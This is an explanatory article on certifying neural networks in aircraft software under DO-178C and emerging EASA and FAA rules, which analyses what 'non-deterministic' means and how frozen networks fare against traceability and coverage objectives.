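# What "non-deterministic" means when certifying neural networks for aircraft

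## How aircraft software is assured and where neural networks enter

Before a new type of aircraft may carry passengers, its maker must convince a regulator that the design is safe. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The design includes the aircraft's software. To argue that this software is safe, makers follow an established practice of documenting what each piece of code is for and how they tested it.

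Neural networks fit this scheme badly. A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. A common objection is that no authority could certify one because it is "non-deterministic". People dispute what the word means, but it appears in official documents. EUROCAE, the European standards body, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to such systems on *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the web page of a committee that is drafting a standard for them. To judge the objection, readers need to know something about what the authorities require of ordinary software and what a network does when it runs.

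### From a hazard to an assurance level

Software assurance starts with the aircraft's functions, well before anyone writes code. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) explains that US regulations require the designer to show that each system performs its intended function and that its failures stay within acceptable limits. Two industry standards, ARP4754A and ARP4761, describe how to do this. Engineers consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed. A display might go blank, or it might show a wrong altitude that nobody notices. The unnoticed error is often worse, because pilots who see a blank display can turn to a standby instrument. The engineers then classify the worst effect of each failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or no safety effect. This class determines the design assurance level (DAL) of the equipment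 that performs the function, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect.

A DAL sets how much evidence regulators need that developers looked for software errors in a planned way and removed them. It is not a failure rate, because software does not wear out as a pump does. Engineers can count how often pumps fail per flight hour, but a software error is present from the first flight and appears whenever the right conditions occur.

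Because the level depends on how the software is used, the same program can need far more evidence in one aircraft than in another. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a system on a small drone even if its failure could cause loss of control, which would be catastrophic on an airliner. Software that only gives advice a pilot can ignore also gets a low level. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) classifies Collins Aerospace's neural network for suggesting cruise altitudes as level D for that reason. The paper adds that a maker cannot claim a lower level on the grounds that the network is only a small component of a larger system.

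### What DO-178C and DO-254 require

Once software has been assigned its level, its developers use DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE issues it as ED-12C, and both the FAA and EASA accept it. The standard lists objectives but doesn't prescribe how to meet them, so a team can use a step-by-step process or an agile one, as *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) points out.

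A high-level requirement might be that an alarm must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Developers refine this into low-level requirements that a programmer can code directly, such as which altitude signal to read, how often to read it and what to do when it is missing. They then write the source code and compile it into the executable object code that runs on the aircraft's computer. At every step they must maintain traceability, which means documented links in both directions between each requirement and the code that meets it. Reviewers can use these links to find requirements that no code meets and code that no requirement called for. Code without a requirement is itself a hazard, because nobody has considered when it might run.

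Dmitriev and colleagues count 43 objectives for verification alone. Many of them require reviews, in which people check that the requirements, design and code are accurate and consistent. At higher levels, someone other than the author has to make more of these checks. Other objectives require tests, which engineers must derive from the requirements because a test derived from the code would tend to confirm whatever the code does.

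The developers then measure structural coverage by running the requirements-based tests and recording which parts of the code they exercise. Any code the tests don't exercise points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. This measurement has three grades, and the alarm shows how they differ. Its code contains one decision with two conditions, "below 500 feet" and "gear up".

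- Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line. A single test in which the alarm sounds may manage that.
- Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both ways, so the engineers add a test in which the alarm stays silent.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires proof that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests here: low with the gear up (alarm), low with the gear down (silence) and high with the gear up (silence).

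| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No safety effect | DO-178C sets no objectives |

The step from level C to level D is larger than it looks in the table, because the objectives for low-level requirements and source code also no longer apply at level D. DO-178C has separate tables of objectives for verifying the design, the code and the testing itself. Dmitriev and colleagues find that only three objectives across all these tables still apply at level D.

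This evidence is of little use unless it applies to the software that flies, so developers use configuration control to keep the two matched. They give every requirement, source file, test and build a version number, and they record and approve each change. When a file changes, they have to determine which of the earlier evidence still holds.

DO-254 (April 2000) applies the same approach to electronic hardware, especially custom and programmable chips too complex to test exhaustively. Designers write requirements, trace them into the design and verify the result as rigorously as the DAL requires. Hardware also breaks and ages, which safety engineers handle separately using failure rates. DO-254 matters for neural networks because a manufacturer can build one into a specialised chip, or configure a chip to run one, instead of writing it as ordinary software.

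### What a neural network does when it runs

Underneath, a neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, perhaps the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and every unit does much the same thing. It multiplies each incoming number by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more stored number called a bias, and applies a simple rule to the sum. One popular rule replaces negative sums with zero. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ then computes

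y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 4, the sum is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, and the unit passes 2 to the next layer. If the second weight were −2, the sum would be −1 and the unit would pass on 0. Real networks have thousands or even billions of weights, but the steps are just as simple. Networks of the same shape differ almost entirely in the values of their weights and biases.

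Those values come from training. In supervised learning, the most common form, a training program runs the network on examples with known correct answers, measures the error in the outputs, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. Running the trained network on an input to get an output is called inference. In the designs that authorities are now considering, training happens on powerful computers on the ground, and only inference happens in the aircraft, usually on a much smaller computer.

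A frozen network is one whose weights no longer change in service. The FAA calls this "learned AI" and contrasts it with "learning AI", which keeps adjusting in operation. A maker of learned AI can use data from the fleet to train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance before it flies, like any software update. Learning AI has no fixed version to examine, so assurance would have to cover the learning process, including the chance that the system learns something wrong and gets worse. In its roadmap, the FAA gave learning AI a lower priority and expected work on assuring it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years.

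Language models, the networks behind chatbots, do the same kind of arithmetic with one more step at the end. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token that could come next. A short routine then turns the scores into probabilities and, depending on its settings, either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. The routine adds that token to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

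### Where the network enters the process

Dmitriev and colleagues propose that a frozen network enter the DO-178C process in place of the low-level requirements. Engineers would train the network as part of system design and then hand the finished model to the software team. Because the model consists of simple arithmetic, a programmer can write source code from it directly, perhaps with some extra text specifying the matrix routines. The written requirements above the model and the code below it would be ordinary. The FAA similarly splits the problem into a model that is "just a mathematical function" and an implementation that is "entirely traditional".

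In the alarm example, an engineer could explain how each low-level requirement followed from the sentence about 500 feet. Nobody can derive ten thousand weights from a sentence in that way, and the FAA accepts that the links designers normally rely on "are broken" between the model and the requirements above it. This gap causes few formal problems at level D, because the objectives for low-level requirements apply only from level C upwards.

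EASA's approach to neural networks is learning assurance, which consists of planned actions to show that errors in a data-driven learning process have been found and corrected. In practice, much of the scrutiny that used to fall on design and code now falls on the data, the training and the trained network's measured performance. The applicant must also state an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work, so that the data and tests can be measured against it.

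### The state of the rules in December 2026

The civil rules for airborne neural networks are still a mix of drafts and case-by-case agreements. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as top-down, starting with standards, and the American approach as bottom-up, starting with applications.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work together with them. It is generic, but Bailey (2025) reported at its launch, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to carry the framework into the regulations of each aviation domain. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026)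 reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its non-binding concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, and to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

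Writing before NPA 2025-07 appeared, Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as accepting "initially" only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no level A or B items, and only networks trained offline by supervised learning. The first limit rules out a network in any role where its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect EASA to revisit both limits as assurance methods improve.

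The industry standard in preparation has the same upper limit. EUROCAE is writing it jointly with SAE International, a US-based engineering society, so it has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. It would leave DO-178C and DO-254 unchanged and add a layer of machine-learning work between the system design and the software or hardware. The draft presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covered non-adaptive networks trained by supervised learning, up to DAL C. An applicant cannot use the standard if the safety assessment gives a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

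The publication date of ED-324 keeps moving. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The working group's page has since given a target of 31 December 2026, and June 2027 for companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning. Publication would also not settle everything, because the FAA has objected that the draft focuses too much on the development process and should instead evaluate the network installed in the aircraft. The FAA wants applicants to give direct evidence of properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input.

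The FAA has no separate regulation for neural networks and expects its existing rules on systems and equipment to be adequate for learned AI. There is no agreed way to show that learned AI complies with those rules, so the FAA settles on one for each project in an issue paper, a document that records a certification question and the answer the FAA and the applicant reach. Collins used this process for its cruise-altitude network. The company first submitted a description of the design, operating conditions, training data and test results, then agreed with the FAA on what would count as compliance.

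Under the 2024 roadmap, such cases were to lead to more general guidance, with draft policy documents by the end of that year and position papers on particular uses in early 2026. The published record suggests slower progress. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), dated 30 March, still labels artificial intelligence an "Emerging Technology/Issue", which its key defines as "No standards or guidance in place yet". Applicants must contact the agency's policy division and may need an issue paper. As of August 2026, Congress was considering a bill that would make the FAA publish a plan for improving the issue-paper process (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*, 2026).

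Military authorities approve combat aircraft under their own airworthiness rules rather than these civil procedures, though they often draw on civil methods such as DO-178C.

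## What certifiers and engineers mean by "deterministic"

The objection that nobody can certify neural networks usually takes this form:

1. Certification requires software to be deterministic.
2. Neural networks are non-deterministic.
3. So nobody can certify a neural network for an aircraft.

The conclusion follows only if "deterministic" means the same thing in both premises, and usually it doesn't. People who assert the first premise tend to mean software whose behaviour engineers specified in advance and then checked, while those who assert the second may be thinking of a chatbot that gives different answers to the same question, a network whose weights nobody can explain, or a camera system that misses an unusual runway.

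In the narrowest sense, "deterministic" means that the same build of the software, given the same input on the same computer, always gives the same output. The second premise is false in this sense for a frozen network on a suitable computer. The network only multiplies, adds and compares stored numbers, and the unit described earlier passes on 2 for the inputs 2 and 3 every time it runs. "Deterministic" can also mean that engineers can trace a program's behaviour to written requirements. The second premise is true in that sense, but the argument is then about traceability rather than chance.

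### Rival uses of the word

On its committee page, EUROCAE cites non-determinism as a difference between AI and "other avionics software". It does so when describing one of the committee's aims, which is to help manufacturers and regulators find "common sense approaches" to certifying AI. EUROCAE therefore accepts some version of the second premise but rejects the conclusion, since the committee exists to write a certification standard.

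The contrast between neural networks and other software is also overstated. *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems* (Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues, 2007), a study for the FAA, describes how ordinary programming languages can introduce non-determinism when two tasks run concurrently. In languages such as Ada, either task may run first, and the order can affect the result. If one task doubles a number and the other adds one, then starting from 3 the result is 7 when the doubling comes first and 8 when the addition does. Avionics engineers were designing out non-determinism well before neural networks were proposed for aircraft. Some manufacturers did so by using "synchronous" languages, in which all tasks advance together in shared time steps. The study repeats reports that Airbus aircraft and the Rafale fighter have control software written in such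 languages.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap contains both sides of the disagreement. The FAA distinguishes learned AI from learning AI and describes the learned kind as "fixed and deterministic algorithms". Five pages later, still discussing learned AI, it mentions the need for formal methods and testing tools that suit the "stochastic nature of AI". Stochastic means governed by chance, so the two descriptions conflict if both concern the network's output. But the later passage is about the broken links between requirements and weights, so "stochastic" most likely means something like learned from data, with performance that engineers have to measure statistically. The FAA doesn't explain the word there.

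Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, call the outputs of machine learning "probabilistic" but "neither random nor unpredictable". Both can be true. A network that looks for runways might output 0.97, which its designers interpret as a 97% chance that a runway is in view. The number expresses a probability, and the same image produces the same number every time. Bezzecchi and colleagues also claim that a network will respond consistently to similar inputs. This is a much stronger claim, because a program can always produce the same output for the same input and still produce very different outputs for two inputs that look the same to a person.

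A glossary by The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, defines a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for a specific input. It notes that people sometimes use the word as a label for conventional, logic-based software, although a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic too. If "deterministic" just means conventional software, the second premise is true by definition and doesn't describe how a network behaves.

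### An argument that joins two problems

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains the reasoning more fully than most, so it is easier to see where the meaning of "deterministic" changes. Zietsman argues that traceability under DO-178C assumes deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input gives the same output, and that a trained network fails this assumption because its behaviour is "not a direct function of its requirements specification". Zietsman then adds that a language model picks its next token by random sampling, so even a fixed model can respond differently to identical inputs. From this Zietsman concludes that engineers cannot verify unambiguous behaviour by repeating tests when a system's output is "non-deterministic by design".

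The step about requirements does not follow, because whether engineers derived a program from its requirements does not determine whether it gives the same output twice. A frozen network that suggests cruise altitudes, with no random step, gives the same altitude for the same flight data every time, yet nobody can trace its weights to a requirement. Conversely, a radio might be required to wait for a random interval before it retransmits, so that two aircraft do not keep blocking each other's messages. A programmer could trace every line of that code to the requirement, but the wait would still differ from one run to the next.

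Zietsman is right about sampling for systems that sample, which include many language models, depending on their settings. The frozen networks in the civil projects and draft standards described above do not sample, so the point cannot support a claim about AI in general. This does not affect Zietsman's main proposal, which is that the documents that govern AI systems, such as the written instructions for an AI agent, should meet completeness rules like aviation's. Zietsman says explicitly that one can assess these documents separately from the system.

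### The rule that tools must be deterministic

The first premise has a narrow basis in the standards. DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, had a rule about software tools, the programs that developers use to write, build or check airborne software. One example is a code generator that turns diagrams into source code. When a tool takes over a step that DO-178B requires, and nobody verifies its output by other means, developers must "qualify" it by producing evidence that it is at least as dependable as the step it replaces. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003) summarise the rule as "Only deterministic tools may be qualified". DO-178B defined a tool as deterministic if it gives the same output for the same input data in the same environment.

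The rule makes sense for tools. Developers qualify a code generator by running it on examples and checking the results, and those checks would be much weaker evidence if the generator could later produce different code from the same diagram. But the rule covers programs on the developers' computers, and a network that runs in the aircraft is airborne software. Someone could argue by analogy that the same standard should be enough for flight software. That seems reasonable, and a frozen network with repeatable output would meet it.

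Even for tools, the FAA did not want to apply the rule too literally. Its 2003 guidelines give two readings:

- On the restrictive reading, the same apparent input must always lead to exactly the same output.
- On the reading that the FAA calls "more accurate", a tool counts as deterministic if its users can establish that the output is correct. The output may vary, provided that every possible variation would pass an appropriate check.

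The FAA's example is a tool in which users draw diagrams. The tool stores each diagram in data tables, and its output depends partly on the order of the rows, which the user does not control. Two users could draw the same diagram and get different but correct outputs. This tool fails the restrictive reading but may meet the looser one. The FAA still required any tool that affects the final executable image, meaning the code that goes into the aircraft, to meet the restrictive reading.

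Kornecki and colleagues were unhappy with both readings. They objected to the looser one because, mathematically, a rule that gives two outputs for one input is not a function, and for their own research they required exactly one output for each input. They also found that companies didn't know how to show that a tool met the determinism requirement, which they concluded was "not realistically testable". One vendor argued that its tool was deterministic because it sorted the blocks of each model by name before generating code. The vendor cited over 6,000 past models as evidence, but admitted that these had tested the tool "only implicitly". Another vendor relied on regression tests, which rerun earlier cases to see whether anything has changed. Most applicants admitted that they did not usually raise determinism.

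This evidence comes from a small group. The study's 2002 surveys drew 28 replies at an FAA conference and 14 from a mailing to over 700 people. The study also included interviews and later follow-ups. The evidence still suggests that when DO-178B was in force, practitioners found the one explicit demand for determinism hard to interpret and often passed over it.

For neural networks, the rule is most relevant to the programs that train them. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks. On the restrictive reading, nobody could qualify such a program. But a tool needs qualification only if nobody verifies its output in other ways. Under EASA's guidance, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants have to qualify the training environment only if they claim credit for it. EASA would rather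 they relied on it as little as possible and concentrated on the finished model, whose weights are fixed before it flies, even if training chose them partly by chance.

### What replaced the rule

DO-178C came with a separate document on tools, DO-330, and the FAA's *AC 20-115C* (2013) explained how to use the two together and how to move over from DO-178B. As Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, describes it, the new approach starts from the harm that a tool's errors could do. Three criteria sort the tools:

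- Criterion 1 covers tools that could put an error into the airborne software, such as code generators.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that could only miss an error, where the developers also use the tool's result as a reason to skip some other check.
- Criterion 3 covers tools that could only miss an error, where the developers claim credit just for the check that the tool performs.

The criterion and the level of the airborne software determine which of five tool qualification levels applies. For example, a criterion 2 tool needs the fourth level if the software is at level A or B, and the fifth and least demanding level if it is at C or D. Developers then have to state what the tool must do and in what environment, test it there, and specify how it should respond to failures so that it doesn't produce wrong outputs. If they upgrade the workstation, they have to assess whether the earlier evidence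 still holds. These duties address much of what the old phrase about "the same environment" did, but with concrete steps for developers to follow.

The FAA's two readings are also gone. Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) deleted chapters 5 to 16 of the earlier text, including the material on tools, because newer circulars covered the topics or the FAA had dropped them. This does not prove that the word has disappeared from the current standards. Rapita Systems' *Our certification authorities are never satisfied with the evidence provided*, a web page from a company that sells verification tools, still cites a DO-178C definition of determinism, which it describes as impossible to demonstrate on multicore processors.

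*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA, describes civil certification as based on the broader idea that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Repeatable output helps engineers verify behaviour, because a test result is more useful if the same input will produce it again, but it doesn't help them specify what the correct behaviour is. The first premise is close to the truth if it means that certification requires specified and verified behaviour, but a program that gives the same output every time may still not meet that requirement.

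An older case shows the gap. Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, recount a 1993 paper by Harrison, Saunders and Saraceni on AI in avionics. By then, engineers had test-flown technology for AI-based pilots. The systems performed very well and were deterministic, but the 1993 authors still judged them hard to certify, for these reasons:

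- The systems could receive too many different inputs.
- Intermediate products of development were missing, which in DO-178B terms would include items such as low-level requirements.
- There were no qualified tools for building and checking them.

The same authors thought that deterministic "knowledge-based systems", which draw conclusions from stored knowledge, could in general meet the objectives of DO-178B. So they didn't think that AI as such was uncertifiable, or that determinism alone decided whether a system could be certified. Schweiger and colleagues summarize the work only briefly, so it is hard to tell how demanding the flight tests were. But the first two reasons, neither of which has to do with chance, reappear almost unchanged in current discussions of neural networks.

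### Five formal definitions

To distinguish the meanings, let x be the input that a tester deliberately gives the program, and y the output.

Repeatable output means that there is a fixed function f such that

y = f(x).

Each x always gives exactly one y, as long as the build and the computer stay the same. The function need not be simple, and nobody needs to understand it. Kornecki and colleagues suggest a stricter model, a bijection, in which each output also comes from only one input. This is too strict, because the landing-gear alarm described earlier gives the same output, silence, at every altitude above 500 feet, and nobody would call it non-deterministic for that reason. Kornecki and colleagues themselves accept that two different inputs to a code generator could produce the same code.

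Sometimes the output also depends on something that the tester didn't record:

y = f(x, h).

Here h is the hidden state of the computing platform, which might include how many other jobs the processor is handling, the order in which it adds a list of numbers, or the chip model. Holding both x and h fixed would fix the output, but to a tester who records only x, the output seems to vary by itself. In the FAA's drawing tool, h is the order of the table rows, which explains why the FAA wrote of the same "apparent" input. DO-178B asked for the same output in the same environment. If the environment includes h, a program with hidden state could satisfy that definition, provided its developers identified and controlled h.

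A random draw is different, because the program is meant to vary:

y ~ p(y | x).

This means the program draws y at random from a set of possible outputs, with probabilities that depend on x. A language model that samples its next token works this way, although the network that computes the probabilities may still be a fixed function. Controlling the computer's environment does not remove this variation unless someone also controls or switches off the random draw.

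Engineers who work on real-time systems often use "deterministic" for timing. They mean bounded execution time, which is to say that the program always finishes within a stated limit. If T is the time it takes and D is the deadline, then

T(x, h) ≤ D

for every input and every platform state that can occur in service. This places no condition on y. A program could give the right answer every time and sometimes give it too late, or always be punctual with answers that vary. Timing also matters in different ways for different programs. One respondent told Kornecki and colleagues that a code generator might take a few minutes or an hour to produce the same code, and that the difference didn't matter. An hour's delay in a flight control computer would obviously be another matter.

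The remaining meaning concerns errors. Let A(x) be the set of outputs that would be acceptable for input x. A program with repeatable output then has a fixed set of inputs on which it is wrong:

E = {x : f(x) is not in A(x)}.

E, the set of inputs the network gets wrong, doesn't change from run to run, but nobody has a complete list of what is in it. Suppose that a frozen runway detector gets one image in 10,000 wrong. Over a million images it will make about 100 errors, scattered across flights seemingly at random. If engineers recorded those 100 images and ran them again on the same build and computer, they would get the same 100 errors. The errors look random because the aircraft encounters those images by chance. Kornecki and colleagues quote a definition of deterministic code from the Software Engineering Institute that includes the sentence "If it fails, it will always fail". Determinism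 in this sense makes errors easier to reproduce and investigate, but it doesn't make them less frequent.

The set A(x) also makes the FAA's two readings precise. The restrictive reading allows only one y for each x. The looser reading allows several, but every y that occurs must lie in A(x). A program that makes random draws could meet the looser condition if every draw were acceptable, while a repeatable network fails it on every input in E. This is a good reason to think the looser reading was closer to what matters for safety, even though it stretches the ordinary meaning of "deterministic".

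Lost traceability is a missing link between f and the written requirements. No experiment on the running program can reveal it, and reviewers find it by looking at the development records. It isn't among these definitions because they all describe relations between inputs and outputs.

### Telling the meanings apart by test

Engineers can separate most of these properties by changing one thing at a time. They should first record the exact build, weights and settings, and save the inputs for replay. They should also compare outputs bit for bit, counting two outputs as a match only if every binary digit is the same, because rounding for the pilot's display may hide small differences.

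Engineers can start by repeating the same input on the same computer with nothing else running. If the outputs differ, the program is making a random draw or depends on hidden state that changes by itself. If they still differ after the engineers switch off any random choice, hidden state is the likely cause. Matching outputs are evidence of repeatability, but not proof. If the output changes at random on one run in a thousand, a hundred repeats would miss this about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and it would take about 3,000 repeats to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Engineers should also check whether the program starts its random number generator from the same stored value each time, since that would make the outputs match even though the program makes random draws.

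Pilots cannot perform this test in flight, because a camera never captures exactly the same image twice. Two approaches to the same runway differ in light, angle and sensor noise. A crew may therefore describe a network as unpredictable when it is repeatable and the input has changed in a way they didn't notice. Replaying the recorded images on the ground can show whether the network is repeatable.

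Next, the engineers can keep the input the same and change the load by giving the computer other work to do at the same time. They should record both the output and the time it takes. If the output changes, it depends on some hidden state that the load affects. If the output stays the same but arrives later, they need to determine whether it could ever miss its deadline. Testing can reveal a missed deadline but cannot rule out a longer delay, because the engineers may not have found the worst combination of input and load.

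Running the same input on another computer tests whether evidence from one machine applies to another. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the computers used for training and those in the aircraft can cause subtle discrepancies. EASA's guidance requires applicants to show that converting the model for the aircraft does not degrade its behaviour, and to reassess the evidence if the platform later changes. Two computers that give different outputs for the same input may still both be deterministic, since each may repeat its own output exactly.

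Finally, the engineers can go back to the original computer and change the input slightly, perhaps by brightening an image or adding a few kilograms to the aircraft's weight. A different output isn't necessarily a fault, because the landing-gear alarm is supposed to change when the aircraft descends from 501 feet to 499. The engineers have to check whether the requirements justify the size of the change. This is the test that bears on the claim that similar inputs get consistent responses, and Bezzecchi and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that networks can be sensitive to small variations. The test finds errors only near the inputs the engineers try, not in the rest of the operational design domain.

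The invented results below show what might happen when a frozen network suggests a cruise altitude and the display rounds it to the nearest thousand feet.

| Test | Output before rounding | Time taken | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input, 3,000 runs | 36,812.4073 ft every time | 40 ms | No sign of a random draw or of hidden state |
| Same input, heavy load | 36,812.4073 ft | Up to 95 ms | Output is unaffected, but the time depends on the load |
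| Same input, ground computer | 36,812.4069 ft every time | 6 ms | The two computers differ in the last digits |
| Aircraft weight raised by 0.1% | 31,204.8815 ft | 40 ms | A very small change in the input moves the output by more than 5,000 ft |

The difference between the two computers is far too small to change the suggested altitude of 37,000 feet here, though the engineers would want to know whether it could change the rounded altitude in other cases. The longer time under load is harmless if the deadline is one second but serious if it is 50 milliseconds. The change in aircraft weight deserves the most attention. The network would return 31,204.8815 feet every time the engineers repeated that input, so it would still count as deterministic in the narrow sense. But unless the requirements explain a drop of more than 5,000 feet, at least one of the two suggestions is probably wrong, and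 the network will repeat it whenever it receives the same data.

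## Frozen networks that repeat exactly but cannot be traced

The second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024) describes how engineers freeze a network. They turn the weights from variables into constants and remove whatever only the training program needed. EASA also wants applicants to confirm that the installed system cannot learn in operation. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, quotes Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace on the result: "Same input, same output every time." Freezing the weights gives this result only if the computer also does the arithmetic the same way each time.

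Freezing the weights does not make them easier to explain, because training adjusted them all together to reduce the overall error. Zietsman quotes a study by EASA and the company Daedalean that uses "statistical rather than deterministic" to describe the link between requirements and implementation, not the network's output.

### Two training runs, two sets of weights

Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data rarely end with the same weights. Sometimes the two networks still compute the same function, for example when the only difference is that two units in a layer have swapped places along with their connections. More often the functions differ too, and two networks that score equally well in tests may give different outputs on new inputs.

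Repeated training may produce different networks, but only one of them will fly. The maker can store that network's weight file under configuration control, give it a version number and run the tests on that exact file. Years later, an investigator could load the same weights and replay a recorded input without repeating the training. Two programmers working from the same specification would also write different programs, and certifiers judge the one the maker delivers.

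Dmitriev and colleagues find that the DO-178C objectives for configuration control apply to any kind of data, though they warn that large data sets may need special attention. In a later project, they found that Git, a common version-control program, handles thousands of image files poorly, so they added a tool that keeps the images on a separate server while Git tracks a small text file that refers to them.

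An archive helps less when the maker finds an error and retrains the network, because the new network may behave differently everywhere, not just near the error. Engineers can use trace links in ordinary code to work out which tests to repeat after a change. A retrained network has no such links, so they have little choice but to repeat all the tests of its behaviour.

EASA therefore asks about the training process as well as the finished network. Objective LM-07-SL calls for evidence that training is reproducible, and LM-11 calls for an analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is when the data or the random starting weights change. EASA does not seem to mean identical weights. It suggests choosing a type of model no more complex than the task needs, so that results vary little from one run to the next. The concern is reasonable because if only one run in ten produces a network that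 passes, that network may have done well on the test data by chance.

Objective LM-03 requires applicants to qualify the training environment if they claim credit for it. An applicant that treats the training program as untrusted and checks the finished network on independent data claims no credit. But if the applicant wants to skip some of those checks on the grounds that the program reliably produces good networks, the program's reliability becomes part of the safety argument and the applicant must qualify the program.

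### Which DO-178C objectives a frozen network can meet

If the trained network takes the place of the low-level requirements, as Dmitriev and colleagues propose, the objectives can be examined one by one to see where the difficulty lies. The table groups similar objectives and combines their analysis for level D with the extra objectives for level C, which they examined in a later paper.

| DO-178C objective | Levels | Can a frozen network meet it? |
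|---|---|---|
| Planning, configuration control, quality assurance, liaison with the authority | A–D | Yes, as for other software |
| High-level requirements exist, are accurate and trace to the system requirements | A–D | Yes, people write and review them in words |
| The code runs on the target computer | A–D | Yes, by ordinary integration tests |
| The code meets the high-level requirements, including for abnormal inputs | A–D | Yes, by testing |
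| Tests cover the high-level requirements | A–D | Yes, by review |
| Low-level requirements exist | A–C | Yes, if the authority accepts the network as such |
| Low-level requirements are accurate and comply with the high-level ones | A–C | By testing only, because reviewers cannot read the weights |
| The code complies with the low-level requirements | A–C | Yes, by comparing the code's outputs with the model's |
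| Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones | A–C | No |
| Developers identify derived low-level requirements and report them to the safety engineers | A–C | No |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | A–C | No |
| Tests execute every statement | A–C | Yes, but the result says very little |

The failures all occur because no one can state the purpose of an individual weight, such as 0.0173. To trace a low-level requirement upwards, or to check that a test covers it, an engineer must be able to pick out that requirement and say what it is for.

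Of the objectives in the "No" rows, the one about derived requirements matters most for safety. A derived requirement is one that designers add without a direct basis in the higher-level requirements, such as a rule for what the landing-gear alarm does while its altitude sensor restarts. Safety engineers need to know about derived requirements because they may create new hazards. Training can also add behaviour that nobody asked for, but no one can list that behaviour for the safety engineers.

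DO-178C allows developers to load configuration tables separately from the program as parameter data files, and a weight file looks much like one. Dmitriev and colleagues reject treating weights this way as a solution to the problem, because the standard would then require the applicant to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a short table of settings but not for a large network, whose weights determine nearly everything it does.

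### Full coverage of a two-unit network

Structural coverage is meant to catch behaviour that nobody asked for, and a very small example shows why it no longer does so for neural networks. Suppose a network computes a suggested turn rate y from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. It has two hidden units of the type described earlier, called rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative sums with zero.

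h₁ = max(0, x₁)
h₂ = max(0, x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

The requirement is that y never exceeds 3 degrees per second. In code, each unit might have its own lines, in the form "if the sum is negative, replace it with zero".

| Test | x₁ | x₂ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | off | off | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | on | off | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | off | on | 2 |
| Not run | 2 | 2 | on | on | 4 |

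Test 1 executes every statement, which is all that level C requires. Tests 2 and 3 then exercise the other outcome of each decision, which gives full decision coverage. Since each decision has only one condition, the tests also achieve MC/DC, the coverage required for level A. All three tests pass, yet the network violates its requirement when both inputs are high.

Full coverage is even easier to reach in real networks, because programmers usually write one loop that handles every unit. A single input that turns one unit on and another off then exercises both sides of the shared branch. Bezzecchi and colleagues also say that a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

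The coverage report leaves out combinations of on and off units. Two units have four on/off patterns, and n units have up to 2ⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many of these patterns can never occur because the units share inputs, but far too many remain to test.

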